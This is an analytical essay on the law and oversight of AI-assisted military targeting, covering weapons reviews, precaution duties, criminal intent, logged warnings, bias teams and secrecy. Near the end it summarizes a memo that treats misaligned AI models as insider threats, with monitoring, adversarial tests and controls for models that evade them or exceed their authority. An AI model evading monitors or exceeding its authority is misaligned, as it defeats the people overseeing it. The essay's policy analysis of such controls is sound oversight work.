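Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges states to determine whether the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. A lawyer can hardly do this for a targeting system without knowing when and how often it fails, so the review gives a state a reason to demand this information. But the article does not require the state to publish the result, and it is disputed whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to treat such software as a means or method of warfare. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of its weapons.

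Pressure for speed affects these reviews too. A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone weapons generally gives reviewers 10 days after they receive the necessary information, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials who deny a request to use one of these weapons must document their reasons. The published summary lists no such duty for officials who approve a request, so a hurried official may find it easier to approve.

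Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. Their expert group was to draft elements of an agreement by consensus and report to a review conference in November 2026. The group's drafts concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, so they would not cover a system like Maven as long as a person approves each target, even if approval takes only seconds.

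An agreement between rival states would also be difficult to verify. Under a Cold War treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that experts have no equally accepted method for AI. They suggest it may be too early for AI arms control and discuss confidence-building measures, in which states reduce risk by being more open with each other. For example, two states could tell each other how they test AI before using it near a disputed border, without revealing the results.

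### The law on ignorance

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. States commonly understand "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The Red Cross regards these duties as customary law that binds every state, and the United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

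An attack on a school may therefore violate Article 57 even if the commander did not know the building was a school, provided that a feasible check would have revealed it. Better software can also make more checks feasible. If an armed force has a program that can compare a target list with recent photographs in minutes, it will find it harder to argue that it had no time to check.

A state can violate international law without any individual committing a crime. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires both intent and knowledge. The accused must mean to cause a consequence, or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events, and must know the relevant circumstances. ICC judges have interpreted this to mean that recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk) is not enough for a conviction. Under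 Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses the accused only if it removes the required intent or knowledge. A commander who honestly believes that a school is a naval base does not intend to attack a civilian building, even if the mistake was careless.

The ICC can also convict commanders for their forces' crimes if the commanders should have known about them. But if everyone involved relied on the same false label, the subordinates may have committed no crime either. A silent failure can therefore lead to an unlawful attack for which the court can't convict anyone.

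Other courts may be stricter. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, and the UN mission concluded that the United States acted recklessly at Minab. US military law also punishes neglect of duty. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members of the ICC, although its judges ruled in 2021 that its jurisdiction extends to Gaza.

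### How a logged warning changes a commander's position

Suppose a commander is about to approve a strike on a building listed as a naval facility. A monitor displays a warning that staff last verified that listing seven years ago and that a recent image shows a football pitch. A log that nobody can alter records when the warning appeared, who opened it and what they did next.

| What happens | Duty to verify the target | Intent and knowledge under the Rome Statute |
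|---|---|---|
| No warning appears, and the commander approves the strike | Depends on what other checks were feasible | The mistake probably rules them out |
| The commander orders another check, which wrongly confirms a naval facility | The log is good evidence of compliance | The mistake probably rules them out |
| The commander has time to check but dismisses the warning | Probably violated | The log shows awareness of a risk, which is probably not enough |
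| A check confirms that the building is a school, and the commander approves the strike anyway | Violated | The log is strong evidence of both |

A warning therefore makes a careless decision much harder to defend, but it does not make every mistake a war crime. It can also protect a commander who ordered a check, or an analyst who raised a doubt that a superior dismissed, because they can prove that they did so.

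The law is less clear when a commander approves many targets at once. In the earlier example, a monitor raised warnings on 58 of 1,000 targets, and 8 of those 58 targets were misidentified. A 14% risk that a particular target is civilian is far from knowledge that it is. But a commander who strikes all 58 without further checks can be almost certain of hitting some civilian buildings, without knowing which. No international court appears to have decided whether this is enough to establish intent. The same question arises if Israeli commanders did accept a 10% error rate for Lavender.

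Logging warnings gives commanders a reason to avoid receiving them, because a commander who received no warning is in a better legal position than one who ignored a warning. A military could counter this by also logging each time someone turns off the monitor. Its rules could also treat failure to run an available check as failure to take a feasible precaution.

### Who could stop a faulty system

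Disclosure has little effect if its recipients can ignore it. An article in Small Wars Journal proposes bias teams of data scientists, operational planners, electronic warfare specialists and allied officers. These teams would try to make a targeting model fail and could block its deployment if it did. At present, according to the article, a programme manager can acknowledge such a team's findings and still field the system as an "acceptable risk". In a similar case, tests of Patriot had revealed the danger to friendly aircraft before the war.

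The power to block would have made those test results harder to ignore. But a team blamed for accidents but not for delays will tend to block too much. A senior official could be allowed to overrule the team, provided they send written reasons to Congress. Small Wars Journal also recommends giving field commanders clear authority to turn off AI assistance, with a manual procedure ready to replace it.

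Supporters of rapid deployment object that an enemy will not wait for these tests. The article argues that testing takes weeks, whereas a friendly-fire disaster could halt operations for months. Whether testing saves time depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose testing takes 3 weeks, a disaster would put the system out of use for 26 weeks, and testing prevents half of such disasters. Testing then saves time on average only if the chance of a disaster without it is above 23% (3 ÷ (0.5 × 26)). If the chance is 5%, testing takes more time than it saves on average, and the better argument for it is that it saves lives. Kane and Chaudhry add that operators avoid systems they do not trust, so a system deployed quickly without testing may go unused.

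*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) proposes treating AI models like employees with access to secrets. US rules define an insider threat as harm by someone with authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", so investigators would not have to prove that a model intended harm. But most of these rules refer to a person or to personnel, so they do not cover AI models. The memo recommends adversarial tests for each use, continuous monitoring that reports and blocks harmful actions, and controls that limit the damage if a model evades both. An agency would define in advance which behaviour would lead to a model losing its access.

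This would be a practical way to deal with agents that exceed their authority, because agencies already monitor users on classified networks. But the memo goes too far when it calls the risk from AI models functionally indistinguishable from the risk from people. An agency can suspend one employee while the rest keep working. If it withdraws a model, every unit using that model loses it at once, so officials will be reluctant to act unless they have a replacement. An update can also change a model's behaviour overnight, so a good record may be weak evidence about the new version. Most of the memo's contributors work at Apollo Research, which tests models for such misbehaviour and could benefit if such tests were required.

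### Secrecy and warnings that help an enemy

If the Pentagon announced that Maven fails in haze, an enemy could use smoke to hide its launchers. Some faults must stay secret, at least until they are fixed. This justifies limiting who receives a warning, but not keeping it from the operator.

| Recipient | What they could receive |
|---|---|
| Operator | The warning for the target at hand, immediately |
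| Commander | Error rates for the conditions expected in the operation |
| Supplier | Enough detail to reproduce and fix the fault |
| Congressional committees | Secret test results and all serious incidents |
| Public | The number of serious incidents and, after repairs, their causes |

The public figures would reveal little to an enemy if they covered a whole year and did not name the system. The armed force would still decide which incidents count as serious, so an inspector with access to the logs should check a sample of the incidents it left out.

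An enemy could also exploit the warnings. If it learns that a football pitch in a satellite image delays a strike, it can paint one next to a missile store. The commander's staff would then need a second kind of evidence, such as drone video of people entering the building, and the delay would sometimes let a real target escape. An armed force can reduce that risk by keeping the exact triggers secret and changing them from time to time.
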